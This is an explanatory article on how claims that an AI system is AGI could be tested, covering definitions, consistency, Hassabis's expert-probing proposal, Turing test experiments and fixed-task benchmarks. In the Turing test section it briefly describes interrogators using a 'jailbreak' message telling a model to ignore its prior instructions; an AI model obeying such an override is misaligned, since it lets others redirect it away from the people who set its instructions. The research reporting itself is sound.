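# Tests for whether an AI system counts as AGI: consistency, robustness and expert probing

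## What is being tested when someone asks whether a system is AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the range of cognitive abilities that humans have. Unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, an AGI could do most of what a person can do by thinking, including tasks nobody had prepared it for. Researchers disagree about exactly what a system must be able to do to count as AGI, and about how to tell whether it can. The disagreement about how to tell became a practical one in September 2026, when the chief executive of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI both suggested that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

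Testers can check a claim that a system is AGI by scoring the system on fixed sets of tasks, or by giving it to experts and measuring how long they take to find an obvious flaw. Both methods require someone to first define what an AGI should have, and the term has never had a single meaning.

### Where the term came from

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that would equal or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

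The phrase spread by another route. Around 2002 (Burnell and colleagues say 2001), the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and needed a better title than their working one, "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for ideas. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative, "strong AI", was already the name of a philosophical thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel still had doubts about "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

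Gubrud's description combined the range of things a system can think about, its ability to learn new ones, and the human work it could take over. Later authors separated these. Legg and Goertzel came to describe AGI by its range, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Murray Shanahan, in a 2015 book, emphasised an AGI's ability to *learn* to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks, took this emphasis on learning furthest. He argued in 2019, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), that benchmark scores measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, a machine that had memorised the answers to every examination ever set would have enormous range but hardly any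 intelligence.

OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defined AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economic value can at least be measured. But "Levels of AGI", a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, pointed out that some mental abilities have no clear price, and that a system might be able to do a job that law or ethics prevents it from doing.

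The same machine can count as AGI under one of these meanings and not under another. Musser collected several in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that AGI arrived with the first large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because people can ask them to do almost anything. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, told him that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. Agreeing on every published test score would not necessarily settle their disagreement.

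Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes the general point that rival standards for AGI measure different quantities, so better measurement will not make them agree. He took the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. He selected the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

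### How broad, and how good

Levels of AGI is the most widely used framework for defining what is being tested. It separates *performance*, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, from *generality*, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. It considers only what a system can do, not how it does it, so consciousness is irrelevant. It requires a system to be able to learn new skills, but not to perform physical tasks.

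| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, as of September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People working through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
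| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

The examples are out of date, but the rows are still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses plain "AGI" to mean the Competent row, which it describes as median human level on most cognitive tasks. It adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, because current models are.

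Performance and generality need separate axes because a system's breadth depends on how good an answer has to be before it counts. Imagine a system called Omnia that accepts any request. Testers try it on 100 kinds of cognitive task, and it produces a sensible-looking answer to all of them. It does at least as well as an unskilled adult on 95, matches the median skilled adult on 40, and reaches the top tenth on 5. Its breadth could therefore be 100, 95, 40 or 5. Someone impressed that Omnia will talk about anything might call it AGI, much as Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig did with the language models of 2023. Morris and colleagues replied that a model which can write code or do mathematics, but is not reliably correct, does not yet perform well enough for its generality to count. On their scale, Omnia is an Emerging AGI and falls well short of Competent.

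If the next version reaches the median on 80 of the 100 tasks, it is unclear whether that counts as "most", because Morris and colleagues decline to name a figure. They expect the right share to be very high and probably below 100 percent, and they leave open which tasks belong on the list and whether some of them are compulsory. A count also doesn't show which tasks the system falls short on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a system ahead of humans in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains in the other 20 percent.

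*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a further objection to the columns, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. They argue that the framework classes systems as either narrow or general, when generality comes in degrees, and they propose five levels of it. This seems right, and it makes a yes-or-no verdict look more like a convention. Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. Their reference point is the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. This scale is continuous and has no point at which AGI begins.

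### What testers work with

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers give to every system. A score of 70 percent means little without a *human baseline* to compare it with, which is the result of people who took the same test under the same conditions, including instructions, answer format and tools.

The choice of people to compare a system with matters as much as the conditions. Burnell and colleagues would recruit a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, while Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. A system that translates clumsily from Finnish would beat nearly everyone in a representative sample of Americans, because almost none of them know any Finnish, but it would lose to almost anyone fluent in both languages. It would therefore score above the human median under the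 first approach but not under the second.

A *harness* is the software that passes a model its tasks and manages its memory and tools, and it can change a test score a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for itself. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with a standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. This raises the question of which score to treat as Astra's. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, since that is what people will actually use. They admit that this has an awkward consequence, because a model then becomes more intelligent when somebody builds better software around it, as a person would by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what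 a test measures, since a history quiz no longer tests memory if the system can search the web.

In *expert probing*, skilled people question the system freely instead of following a fixed list. They choose each task in light of the system's earlier answers and try to make it fail. A precursor is Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a human judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The best-known current proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who would have experts look for an obvious flaw over an extended period, alongside the benchmarks. Experts can pursue a weakness wherever there seems to be one, but the results are harder to compare because no two systems face quite the same questions.

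### Three things people mean by "consistent"

Critics often say that a system cannot be AGI because it is inconsistent. They may mean any of three things, and the example of a restaurant cook can illustrate each one.

*Evenness* means not being far weaker in any domain than in the others. A cook who makes superb sauces but cannot boil rice lacks it. The opposite is *jaggedness*, which means being very strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others.

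*Repeatability* means succeeding every time at the same task. A cook lacks it if an omelette made with the same eggs and pan comes out perfect on Monday and burnt on Tuesday. Language models have the same problem. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can give wildly different results when it repeats a task, particularly one with many steps.

*Robustness* means still succeeding when the wording or setting changes, or when someone is trying to cause a failure. A cook lacks robustness if they make good omelettes at home but fail in a borrowed kitchen, or when a customer asks for "eggs folded over cheese" instead of an "omelette".

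Two systems with the same average score can fail in different ways. Suppose systems A and B each take a test of 100 tasks five times, and both average 80. System A fails the same 20 tasks on every run, while system B fails a different 20 each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish two such cases. A user may well prefer A, because they can learn which tasks not to give it. But A could be the weaker candidate for AGI if any adult can do the 20 tasks it fails.

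Researchers also use "consistency" in different senses. Rabanser and colleagues use it only for repeatability. They treat robustness separately, with the example of a system that understands "cancel my subscription" but struggles with "end my plan", and they leave deliberate attacks out of their study. Morris and colleagues use the word for evenness across tasks when they remark that individual humans "lack consistent performance across all possible tasks" but are still generally intelligent. So if one person says that a model is too inconsistent to be AGI and another answers that people are inconsistent too, both can be right because they mean different things by the word. The rest of this text uses "consistency" as the umbrella term and makes its specific claims in terms of repeatability, robustness and evenness.

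### A definition is not a test

A definition of AGI states what an AGI is, while a test states what evidence would show that a system is one. A driving exam is likewise distinct from the ability to drive. Levels of AGI provides a definition. It discusses what a good benchmark would contain but states explicitly that it does not propose one.

If AGI is defined as whatever passes a given test, the test can never be wrong, so passing it doesn't show whether the system has the abilities that made the question interesting. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined human intelligence this way in 1923, when he wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test". Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes the line as conceding the whole argument. The same essay cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about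 $100 billion in profits. Such a rule may suit a contract, but meeting the profit target wouldn't show whether the systems have those abilities either.

A test for AGI can wrongly pass a system or wrongly fail one. The most common cause of a wrong pass is leakage. If the questions or their solutions were in the training data, a high score reflects memory rather than the reasoning the testers meant to measure. Human judges can make a similar error. Morris and colleagues observe that the imitation game in practice often shows how easy people are to fool.

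A test can also fail a system that should pass. An odd question format can trip up a machine or a person with the underlying ability, which is why Burnell and colleagues want several formats for every faculty. A harness that throws away a model's notes can also make a capable model fail. Sometimes the test fits a different definition of AGI. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, once proposed five tasks for recognising AGI, including cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without a bug. A system without a body would fail the first, although most definitions of AGI don't require a body, and most humans would fail the second. Researchers can check a proposed test by giving it to ordinary adults, whose general intelligence nobody doubts. If they can't pass, the test requires more than human generality.

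A stricter test usually passes fewer systems that are not AGI but fails more that are. Morris and colleagues write that, to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. Showing that a system is an AGI takes more evidence, and no list of passes is as conclusive, because nobody can write down every task that a general intelligence could do. They therefore settle for a practical standard. A system qualifies if it passes most of a broad benchmark, including tasks that testers keep adding, and its undiscovered failures are likely to be too specialised or atypical to matter. Experts are needed to probe the system because it is hard to judge the importance of failures nobody has found.

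## How would a test by expert probing work?

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, described his test in two interviews in 2025. Since August 2026 he has been DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. The two versions of the test differ in ways that would matter to anyone running it.

### The two versions

Demis Hassabis described this test in May 2025, when the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him on stage at Google's developer conference (*Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, 2025). Kantrowitz asked why he still cared about the term AGI. Hassabis answered that people were conflating what a typical person can do with what the human brain can do as an architecture, which includes the achievements of Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. He uses the term AGI for the second. He said the systems of 2025 fell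 short of that standard and were also too inconsistent to count as fully general. Anyone could find an obvious flaw in a chatbot within minutes, such as a piece of high-school maths or a simple game it couldn't manage, whereas a team of experts should need a couple of months to find one in an AGI.

His figures are rough. In the fuller transcript from Singju Post, he says "like a couple of months" and "maybe a team of experts".

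In July 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Demis Hassabis how anyone would know that AGI had arrived. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he would test the system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that humans can do. He would perhaps also give a few hundred of the world's top experts, each as eminent in their subject as Terence Tao is in mathematics, "a month or two" to find an obvious flaw in the system. If they found none, he thought, one could be fairly confident that it was fully general.

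The May version is about how long it should take to find a flaw, while the July version sets a deadline for the search. If a system's first obvious flaw would take ten weeks to find, the system does well under both versions, but it passes the July version only because the experts stop in week eight, before anyone finds the flaw. The size of the search makes a bigger difference. Ten experts working forty hours a week for eight weeks put in 3,200 hours, and three hundred experts put in 96,000. A system could easily survive the smaller search and fail the larger one, so "a couple of months" means little unless the number of experts is also specified.

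The large set of tasks tests for consistency, and Hassabis described it as blanket testing. If a system writes good legal summaries but can't read an analogue clock, a list of tens of thousands of tasks will probably include a clock, and a computer can do much of the marking. The experts look for failures that nobody anticipated when writing the list, and they can follow up on the system's answers. A physicist who gets a correct answer about a lever can move the pivot, then bend the lever, then ask why the earlier answer no longer holds. It makes sense to run the fixed tasks first, so that several hundred eminent scientists don't spend their time finding flaws that a script could have found overnight.

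Hassabis uses "consistency" in slightly different senses. He complained to Fridman of "jagged", or uneven, intelligence, and whether that should disqualify a system is a separate dispute. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he described a lack of robustness instead. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums, Says Demis Hassabis* reports him saying that systems which reach gold-medal standard in mathematics competitions still make simple errors when someone rephrases a question. He also said that AGI had not arrived, and named two other gaps: systems don't keep learning after training, and they can't plan over years.

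A long test by experts is well suited to finding out whether a system fails to retain what it learns. An expert can teach it an unfamiliar method in week one and check in week six whether it can still use it. But a two-month test is too short to reveal failures in carrying out a plan that spans several years.

Hassabis expects the question to become practical soon. In July 2025 he gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he was still saying five to ten years in December 2025, but told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October 2026 that it could be two to three years away.

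### Reinventing relativity

Hassabis also wants evidence of invention, because a system might make no obvious mistakes and still never produce a new idea. He calls such inventions "lighthouse moments". His model for them is Move 37, which astonished professional Go players when DeepMind's AlphaGo program played it in 2016, although he would ask for more than a new strategy in an existing game.

He suggests giving a system everything people had written up to 1900 and seeing whether it comes up with special and general relativity, as Einstein did. He also suggests testing whether it can invent a game as deep, elegant and beautiful as Go. He would probably want several such feats, in more than one domain, before he called a system general.

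The cut-off year in the Einstein test varies between accounts, and it changes what the system has to do. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and completed general relativity in 1915. With a cut-off of 1900, the system has to find both theories, as well as Hermann Minkowski's 1908 geometry of spacetime, which Einstein used in general relativity. With a cut-off of 1911, for example, it would already have special relativity and Minkowski's geometry.

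Either result would be hard to interpret. The system might fail only because too little text survives from before the cut-off to train a capable model. It might succeed because later knowledge leaked into its training data, for example through a modern editor's footnote in a reprint of a Victorian textbook. The testers also know the answer, which makes it hard for them to ask the question fairly. If they tell the system to reconcile the laws of motion with the behaviour of light, they have already done part of Einstein's work, since he had to see that this was the problem worth solving. Hassabis similarly distinguishes solving a mathematical conjecture from proposing one. The game test has no answer key, and players would need a long time to find out whether a new game was as deep as Go.

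Nearly everyone who has ever lived would fail the Einstein test, so it can't be a requirement for anyone who defines AGI by the median adult. This isn't a defect for Hassabis, because his standard is the best that human brains have done. But that standard is very demanding, because he would require a single system to have a range of abilities that no single human being has.

### Would experts be fair judges?

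Fridman doubted that a panel of experts would judge a system fairly. He thought they might, within weeks, take the incredible things it could do for granted and focus on whatever it still got wrong. People can be misjudged in the same way, and he said some of his own listeners hear him stutter and decide he is bad at talking. He wondered whether one or two astonishing achievements would be a better test than ten thousand tasks.

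I expect this to happen in practice, because which flaws look obvious depends on what the judge has come to expect. A historian might be amazed on the first day that a system can read seventeenth-century handwriting. By the fifth week her standard might have risen so much that she reports a misread abbreviation as an obvious flaw, even though the system has not got worse and her colleagues misread abbreviations too.

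Hassabis agreed with Fridman and described the lighthouse moments, which he would look for as well as checking for holes. This adopts Fridman's suggestion but doesn't address his worry, since a system that invents a wonderful game can still fail because a tired historian has raised her standard. A better remedy would be to have the experts also question human specialists through the same text window, without knowing who is who. Failures they reported just as often in the humans would then not count against the machine.

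Experts can also mistake a good answer for a bad one. Fridman asked whether the best players make moves that others at first dismiss as errors, and said that when he reviews code from an AI he sometimes has to consider that he is the one who is wrong. Hassabis replied that players work out afterwards why a strange move was good, and that the result of the game settles the argument. He also expects a capable system to explain itself. He said he couldn't find Garry Kasparov's best moves but could follow Kasparov's explanation of them. In chess, the result of the game can show that an expert was wrong, and so can running the code in programming. History and law have no such check, so somebody else would have to confirm a reported flaw before it counted.

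### What the proposal leaves open

The proposed test depends largely on what counts as an "obvious" flaw, which Hassabis doesn't define. His examples are elementary, but he would recruit some of the best people in the world, and noticing a mistake in high-school maths doesn't require a mathematician of Terence Tao's ability. If a flaw has to be obvious to anybody, a few thousand ordinary users might find it sooner than a few hundred professors. The test becomes much stricter if a flaw only has to be obvious to an expert. For example, a number theorist may immediately see that a proof assumes what it sets out to show, while most readers would miss the error. This stricter reading fits Hassabis's definition of AGI, though not his elementary examples.

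He doesn't say who would choose the experts or judge their findings. Both jobs need someone without a stake in the result. The first person to find a disqualifying flaw in a celebrated system would become well known, while its developer could lose a great deal of money. Google DeepMind could hardly judge the findings, since it builds candidate AGI systems itself.

It is also unclear how many failures should disqualify a system. A few hundred people working for two months might ask it millions of questions. If it gets an easy sum wrong once in 100,000 attempts, somebody will probably see it happen. Disqualifying a system for a single error would then rule out one that is more reliable at arithmetic than any of the people testing it. The organisers could count a failure only if the experts can reproduce it or find a whole class of similar ones.

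Experts who can use other AI systems to generate thousands of trick questions will find more flaws than experts who have to type their own. The harness also matters, as it does for benchmarks. The organisers would have to decide whether the developer may change the system during the test. If the developer fixes each flaw as it is reported, the experts will be testing a different system by the end. The usual solution is to freeze the system, but a frozen system can't show the continual learning that Hassabis says an AGI should have. One compromise would be to let the system learn from its conversations but not let the developer change it.

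### How other interactive tests settle these points

In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a woman and with a man who pretends to be her. Turing asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the woman as often if a machine took the man's place. He did not specify how long the test must last or how skilled the judges must be for a machine to pass. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five-minute length and 70 percent pass mark often attached to the test come from a separate prediction. Turing expected that by around 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of a correct identification after five minutes.

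Later organisers had to fill the gaps, and some did it badly. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, ran from 1991 to 2019. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, report the usual complaints that its untrained judges decided quickly and under tight constraints, which encouraged gimmicks.

The most carefully specified version comes from a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wagered that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who wagered that none would. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules. In each trial, three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, for two hours apiece. A trial therefore has 24 hours of interviews, six of them with the computer, and a session has at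 least three trials. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three humans.

Kurzweil and Kapor also settled some details that Hassabis leaves open. Under their rules, each of them or a stand-in sits on a committee, those two members choose a third, and the committee appoints the judges. The judges must be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, so they cannot have help from an AI. A similar committee would suit Hassabis's test, with the developer and a prominent sceptic each naming one member.

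The forecasting site Metaculus has collected predictions since 2020 on the question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, so it needs a precise test for when this has happened. Its criteria include a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which participants can send images and audio as well as text, and judges are instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions. The same system must also assemble a complicated model car, answer examination questions across many subjects and solve programming problems. As in Hassabis's proposal, a candidate has to pass both open questioning and fixed tasks.

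An adversarial test can still have a low pass mark. In Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), all the human participants should be trying to make the AI fail, but it passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 percent of the human participants. With five human participants, the AI needs only half the judges to rate it as more human than one of them. In October 2025, forecasters expected an AI to pass in May 2029.

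Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, proposed a test that doesn't require imitation. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) argues that the Loebner Prize rewarded systems for simulating human typing errors, when people want AGI to do useful work. In his test the candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with a web browser and video-calling software. A judge designs several days of work and keeps the plan secret. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

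Ng prefers this to a benchmark because developers end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to any test set they can see in advance. His test also lasts long enough for a system to learn something and use it. But it is narrow, because a machine that passes one judge's test has shown only that it can work in a call centre. It would take many judges with different jobs in mind to show that the machine was general.

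| Test | Length | Judges | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game, 1950 | Not fixed | An interrogator of unspecified skill | The interrogator errs as often as when a man imitates a woman |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet, 2002 | Two hours for each judge with each candidate | Three people whom a joint committee appoints | Fools two of three judges and ranks level with two of three humans |
| Metaculus's general AI question, 2020 | Two hours | Judges with instructions to ask difficult questions | Passes "reliably", and meets the other criteria |
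| Hassabis's July version, 2025 | A month or two | A few hundred top experts | No obvious flaw found |
| Ng's work test, 2026 | Several days | A judge who designs the work | Does the job as well as a skilled human |

Hassabis's test is the only one of the five that doesn't compare the machine with a human candidate. In return, the machine can show all its abilities, because the experts know they are questioning a machine. In a Turing test, it would have to hide whatever it does better than people, because an instant answer to a long multiplication would reveal that it is a machine.

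### What happened when people ran a Turing test

Turing test experiments give some idea of how much these choices matter. The best-known ones first appeared in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), gives the full design and adds a longer replication.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with two witnesses side by side, one human and one machine, and then had to say which was the human. Participants took turns as interrogator and witness. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

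GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B were each tested with two prompts. The first contained little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human. The second added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o, an older model, received only the first prompt. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that the interrogators could recognise a weak machine.

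| Machine witness | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the human. Both models passed with the persona, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than they chose the real person. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program. The persona was a paragraph of instructions given to the same model. It can't have made GPT-4.5 more intelligent, so the test must have been measuring something else. Bergen now describes that as "humanlikeness", in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

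A score of 73 percent is odd in another way. Rahimov and colleagues, writing about an earlier study by the researchers who reported this score, argue that a machine should never beat humans at being human, and that when it does, the experimenters have made a mistake. I think they have a point. If interrogators couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the machine as the human about half the time. Picking it 73 percent of the time means they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

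Five minutes is very little time, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with a compulsory fifteen minutes per game. They recruited 205 new participants from Prolific, ran 396 games, and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The games had nearly three times as many messages, but the extra time did not allow these judges to identify the two language models reliably. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59 percent of the time and LLaMa 56 percent, both with the persona, compared with 17 percent for ELIZA.

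Other studies suggest the opposite. Rahimov and colleagues cite an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues in which interrogators had no time limit and identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97 percent of the time. The extra time probably explains only part of that result, because GPT-4 Turbo was an older model and Jones and Bergen's interrogators identified GPT-4o within five minutes in 79 percent of games.

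Rahimov and colleagues also tested the same models under two sets of conditions. In the simple test, people chatted with a single partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was human. In the enhanced test, they first had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and then had five minutes with a human and a machine side by side. Correctly identifying the human doubled the pay of both the tester and the human witness, from 50 cents to a dollar. An off-the-shelf language model passed the simple test and failed the enhanced one. Because several conditions changed at once, it is impossible to tell which mattered most, but the result clearly depended on how hard the test made it for a machine to pass as human.

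How judges use their time may matter more than how much they have. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61 percent of conversations included small talk about things like jobs and daily routines, and only 12 percent tested knowledge or reasoning. The interrogators who did best typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as one telling it to ignore everything that came before. Few people tried either, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these tricks worked or whether the people who thought of them were better interrogators. Participants who said they knew more about language models did not consistently do better. These games fall far short of Hassabis's proposal, in which several hundred specialists would spend weeks on questions from their own fields, trying to find out what the system can't do.

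## How do tests based on fixed tasks reach a verdict?

Reaching a verdict on AGI from a list of tasks requires deciding which abilities matter, choosing tasks that use them, measuring how well people do, scoring a system's answers and setting the score it must reach. Four test designs from the end of 2024 to March 2026 handle these steps very differently.

### What each test measures

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each one. To work out which abilities this covers, the team used the theory behind most modern intelligence tests for people.

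*Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory* classifies human mental abilities. It is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. Suppose many people take a vocabulary test, a general-knowledge quiz, a maze and a jigsaw puzzle. People with large vocabularies will probably also do well in the quiz, and people who are good at mazes will probably be good at jigsaws. Psychologists infer that the vocabulary test and the quiz both draw on acquired knowledge, while the maze and the jigsaw both draw on an ability to handle shapes. People who do well on any one of the four also tend to do a little better than average on the rest, which suggests that something more general also affects their scores.

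The theory arranges these abilities in three layers (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction or scanning a complicated scene. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory, and the top layer is a single factor for general intelligence, *g*. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who combined earlier versions of the theory and is a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, and reorganised the others into ten domains. Three cover knowledge and schooling (general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing), and three cover memory (working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval). The other four are reasoning about new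 problems, vision, hearing and speed.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also identified ten abilities, which they call *faculties*, but drew on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the eight at once.

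The two lists differ on what belongs to general intelligence. Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks's score. Burnell and colleagues would still measure speed, but they leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They treat social cognition as a whole faculty, whereas Hendrycks gives two points out of a hundred to theory of mind (working out what other people believe) and counts a few other social skills towards knowledge and vision. A slow system that understands people well would therefore look better under Burnell's DeepMind framework.

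*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, defines an AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can learn, and do so as efficiently. The foundation's benchmark tests this ability to learn rather than trying to cover the whole mind. It consists of small games that no player has seen before. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach that goal.

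Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list achievements instead of abilities. Gary Marcus, the critic whose five earlier tasks for recognising AGI included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, made a bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They named ten tasks for an AI:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its plot and know when to laugh.
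2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
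8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

They left out physical tasks this time, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in robot hardware.

### Choosing the tasks

*A Definition of AGI* describes each ability, gives sample questions and leaves testers to find the best available test, with no fixed set of questions. A tester might ask how many times the letter "r" appears in "raspberry", or play the opening of "White Christmas" and ask for the next word. The paper usually treats good results on an existing benchmark as necessary but not sufficient evidence of an ability.

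Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities because a system's strength in one area can hide a weakness in another. A chatbot with no lasting memory can seem to remember a client if somebody pastes all the past correspondence into each new conversation. A tester can expose the weakness by asking on Tuesday what was said on Monday, without supplying the transcript. Rules about tools serve the same purpose. The system may search the web for questions about current affairs but not for the commonsense questions.

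Another advantage of taking the ten domains from an existing theory is that they are fixed in advance. Aguilera Briones observes that nobody can therefore drop a domain where a favoured system does badly without openly revising the test. For example, a developer whose model has no long-term memory can't simply redefine general intelligence as the other nine domains.

The theory describes people, though, and machines need not have the same structure. A person who can follow a complicated novel can almost always remember a week later that they read it, but a language model may be able to follow the novel without remembering it later. For this reason, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns against expecting too much from the theory.

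A score based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory may measure an ability well without predicting anything else well, and each of these uses needs its own evidence. The theory gives testers a good reason to include memory in a test for AGI, but much less reason to assume that a machine's memory score will predict how well it runs an office, even if the same score would help predict this for a person.

Burnell and colleagues set conditions for tasks but don't supply the tasks. Each task should isolate one faculty, stay private so that developers can't train on it, and pass an audit by an independent third party, and the tasks should vary in difficulty. Few existing tests qualify, because many of the good ones are public and there are large gaps in the coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, Google DeepMind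 launched a public competition to build the missing tests. The framework is therefore a plan for a test, and its profiles describe hypothetical systems.

The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small game studio to build its tasks from scratch. The designers could use only ideas that need no schooling, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. Except on the easy opening levels, random play was supposed to succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

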